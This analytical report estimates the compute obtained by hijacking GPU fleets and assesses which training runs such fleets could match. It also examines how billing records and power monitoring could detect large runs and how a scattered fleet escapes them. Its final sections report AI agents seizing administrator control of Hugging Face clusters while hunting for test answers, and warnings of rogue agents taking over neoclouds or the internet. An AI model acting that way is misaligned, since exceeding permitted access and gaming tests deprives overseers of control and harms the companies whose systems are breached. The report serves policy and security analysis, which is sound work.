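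If two of the assumptions are wrong, the total would usually fall below the threshold. A fleet of 9,300 A6000s held for 34 days could have performed only 1.7×10^24 FLOP. The same fleet held for seven months, with only 60% of each machine's capacity available, could have performed 6.4×10^24 FLOP. Both cases are plausible because the A6000 is the only GPU model the researchers named.

Without this row, the largest total in the table is 3.4×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The first ShadowRay campaign could have passed that threshold if its clusters were much larger than assumed, but no published count supports this.

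### Which unknown matters most?

The thousand-node cluster is a good test because its price limits how many GPUs it could have had. The next table varies the number of A100s and the length of the intruders' access, with utilisation fixed at 40%. The highest GPU count assumes that A100s accounted for all of the cluster's rental value. The two lower counts are the minimum and maximum if 950 of the nodes were CPU machines.

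| A100s in the cluster | 8 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 1.3×10^22 | 1.5×10^23 | 6×10^23 |
| 45 | 3.9×10^21 | 4.4×10^22 | 1.8×10^23 |
| 5 | 4×10^20 | 5×10^21 | 2×10^22 |

Every figure in the table would halve at 20% utilisation and fall to a quarter at 10%. An intruder could easily get utilisation that low, since Covenant-72B's participants got only about 24%, even though they had much better hardware and were paid to keep it running.

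The compute estimate for this cluster depends most on how long the access lasted. A year of access gives 46 times as much compute as the eight days that the published dates support. The GPU count changes the estimate by a factor of 30 and utilisation by a factor of four. With the lowest value for all three, the cluster could have performed only about 10^20 FLOP, some 5,500 times less than the highest estimate.

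Higher utilisation would not close the gap to 10^25 FLOP. Even if 152 A100s ran at 100% of their peak speed for a year, they would perform 1.5×10^24 FLOP.

The estimate of PoeLLM's total compute depends more on the share of servers with GPUs than on how long the botnet ran. Traffic records cover its six months, but the total could be anywhere from about 10^22 FLOP, if no server had a GPU, to 1.6×10^24 FLOP, if every server had an A100, which is a factor of 160. Counting the GPUs in even a small random sample of the victims would narrow this range far more than a better count of the servers.

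### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so only about 12 to 16 million were probably running.

If criminals had held both ShadowRay fleets, PoeLLM, REF3364, the Open WebUI servers and NadMesh at once, they would have had about 810 H100-equivalents, or between one in 15,000 and one in 20,000 of the world's running AI chips. This total uses the table's highest estimate for each, leaving out the billion-dollar reading. The combined fleet would have taken a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

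A single developer has far more compute than the hijacked fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents available in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate is better than most because OpenAI disclosed its data centres' total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts.

At 40% utilisation, all of those chips together would need roughly 35 to 80 minutes to match the first ShadowRay fleet's seven months of work, as estimated from its clusters. They would need 8 to 15 minutes to match the most the thousand-node cluster could do in a year. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, so its research chips alone would need about twice as long.

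The first ShadowRay campaign ended in March 2024, so it is fairer to compare it with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute at about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which is 220 to 540 times the cluster-based estimate for ShadowRay.

It also makes the billion-dollar reading harder to believe. The intruders would have needed 9,300 H100s, 9% as many as OpenAI had, when companies were struggling to buy them.

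The gap grows each year unless the hijacked fleets grow too. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's quadrupled. A fleet that stayed the same size that year would have seen its share of the world's stock fall by about two-thirds.

There are also more chips to steal, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the running total at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller AI companies, services that run open models, and recommendation systems. Some of the chips are at small companies and research groups like those that left their Ray clusters open.

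### Which runs could the fleets match?

The next table compares the fleets with named training runs. The middle column assumes that all of a fleet's machines formed one stable cluster. The last column applies Rahman's efficiency factor, η, and the memory limits of each site. The "10-billion example" is the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model, which takes 6×10^22 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens.

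| Fleet | Largest run matched as one stable cluster | Largest run matched after scattering losses |
|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay, by value | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
| First ShadowRay, high cluster estimate | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 8B |
| First ShadowRay, low cluster estimate | DeepSeek-V2 | 10-billion example |
| PoeLLM, an A100 in every server | DeepSeek-V2 | None |
| PoeLLM, an A100 in one server in ten | 10-billion example | None |
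| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster for a year | gpt-oss-20b or Covenant-72B | The same, if its GPUs share a fast network |
| REF3364 | gpt-oss-20b | 10-billion example |
| Open WebUI | 10-billion example | None |
| NadMesh | 10-billion example | None |

Limited memory rules out PoeLLM. At an η of 0.15, its 800 A100s would still do about 2.4×10^23 FLOP of useful work, but one 80-gigabyte card can hold only about 5 billion parameters during training. The operator could use that compute to train a 5-billion-parameter model on up to 8 trillion tokens, though this estimate is optimistic because η is lower for small models. The resulting model might be useful.

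The thousand-node cluster loses the least compute because its machines were already connected as a cluster. If it had 152 A100s on a fast network, intruders who kept them for a year could use ordinary training methods.

Comparisons between the other cases and named runs are less meaningful. The Mykolaiv case involved enough compute in theory to train Llama 3 8B, but it was probably spread over some 17,800 small virtual machines without GPUs, many more sites than Rahman's model covers. The hosting company's loss would have paid for as much compute as Covenant-72B used if the thief had rented only A100s, but the loss doesn't show how many machines ran at once. The Microsoft bill and the 2020 supercomputer break-ins correspond to less compute than the smallest run in the table.

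Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to match an older model. At the threefold yearly rate, matching GPT-4 would take about 4.5×10^23 FLOP by autumn 2026. The thousand-node cluster could do that within a year at its ceiling, and a fleet like the first ShadowRay could do it in seven months at the high estimate, even after losses from scattered machines. But the compute requirement could be off by a factor of four or more in either direction. An intruder would also need a good training recipe and clean training text, and would have to get the run right almost the first time.

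### Is frontier compute too big to steal?

One view is that a frontier run is too large and too concentrated for anyone to steal the compute for it unnoticed. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take 163,000 H100s, and few sites have that many.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the methods regulators could use to detect large training runs. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power use for billing and fraud detection. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from such signals, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

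Power use is hard to hide at this scale, and someone would probably question it if it all appeared on one company's electricity bill. The 3,250 H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days could use about 55,000 kilowatt-hours a day, at 700 watts each and not counting cooling. By comparison, BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training.

However, a hijacked fleet has many owners, and each sees only a small part of it. Ansari notes that a provider's records don't cover other providers or privately owned machines, and that the recognition software becomes less accurate when training is spread across several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work. Customer identity checks wouldn't help much either, because an intruder on a stolen account appears under the victim's name.

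Past reporting rules would not have covered a hijacked fleet either. Biden's executive order on AI applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. Even if the compute hijacked in ShadowRay was worth a billion dollars, it would be less than a tenth of that threshold.

Scattering a fleet to hide it also makes it much less useful, as Rahman's model of the losses shows, and each owner can notice the theft without knowing about the others. An efficient run needs a few large clusters, whose owners are the most likely to check what their GPUs are doing. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could train a model on Grok 4's scale with hijacked GPUs, but a much weaker reason to doubt a 10^24 FLOP run, for which two well-equipped sites could be enough if the intruder kept access for two years.

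### Are smaller models dangerous enough?

Puri argues that safeguards aimed at high-compute models leave serious gaps, because small models are becoming dangerous too. To test this, Puri took real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, including an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum. Puri broke each case into the text, images and audio it required, then measured how much compute a V100 GPU needed to generate them. The simulation was repeated many times, varying uncertain details such as message length and model size.

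Ten V100s were more than enough for the highest estimate in every campaign. They have about the same peak speed as 1.3 H100s and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. If NadMesh's 16 active bots had one A100 each, their combined peak speed would be about four times that of the ten V100s.

This evidence has two limits. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns successfully. And the simulation measures the compute needed to run existing models, which is far less than training takes, so it doesn't show that a criminal would gain anything by training a model on stolen GPUs.

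A sceptic could add that if ten old cards are enough, hijacked fleets hardly matter, because a criminal can simply buy the cards.

That seems right for ordinary fraud, but it supports Puri's larger point that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP does nothing about this kind of harm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because legitimate work Puri measured, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. Stricter limits on compute would therefore restrict those users first.

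### Could someone take over a whole GPU rental firm?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, is worried about neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. In a post on X, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, he wrote that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next time AI agents go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". If he is right, one break-in could yield more GPUs than all the documented campaigns combined, so the small size of past fleets offers little reassurance.

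The best evidence for his claim about security is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), for which Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. On some shared systems they could see information about other customers, read their data, or break out of their own part of a server and take control of the whole server. In the worst case, a chain of weaknesses let them run programs on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. They used only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old.

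The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes the rogue-agent part of the warning more plausible. According to Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several of the company's clusters on 11 July, and Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July. OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for the answers to a test, so they weren't trying to take computing power.

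Two days of access isn't long enough for much training, since reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 146,000 H100s. With 30 days, 9,800 H100s would be enough, but a run the size of Grok 4 would still take 488,000. Sutskever's warning, however, is about running copies of a model, which an intruder could start doing within hours.

The neoclouds took no more than 90 days to fix each weakness that Nanos and colleagues reported. Frontier developers usually rent whole physical machines and give the rental company little access to their systems, so breaking into the company wouldn't automatically give an intruder control of those GPUs. CoreWeave says it builds access controls and encryption into its cloud, and Nebius says it has brought in the security company CrowdStrike, according to Asianet Newsable.

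Experts also disagree about how capable rogue agents are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a more capable group of agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes the means as a persistent botnet. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that agents have already broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but a full escape remains hypothetical.

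Some researchers blame the humans in charge. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security of OpenAI's test environments "extremely lax", according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. They may well be right, but that offers little reassurance about neoclouds, because Sutskever accuses them of lax security too.

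A busy neocloud would be hard to exploit for long, since paying customers would notice if their GPUs slowed down or disappeared. Idle GPUs don't have that protection, and there may soon be more of them. ITPro's *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* reports that the market has around 200 neoclouds and that many are struggling to borrow. Musk expects a lot of computing power to end up stranded in unfinished data centres. His company competes for the same customers, so he isn't neutral, and GPUs in an unfinished building may not be connected to the internet. But a neocloud that is running out of money could have working GPUs that sit idle and too few staff to watch them.
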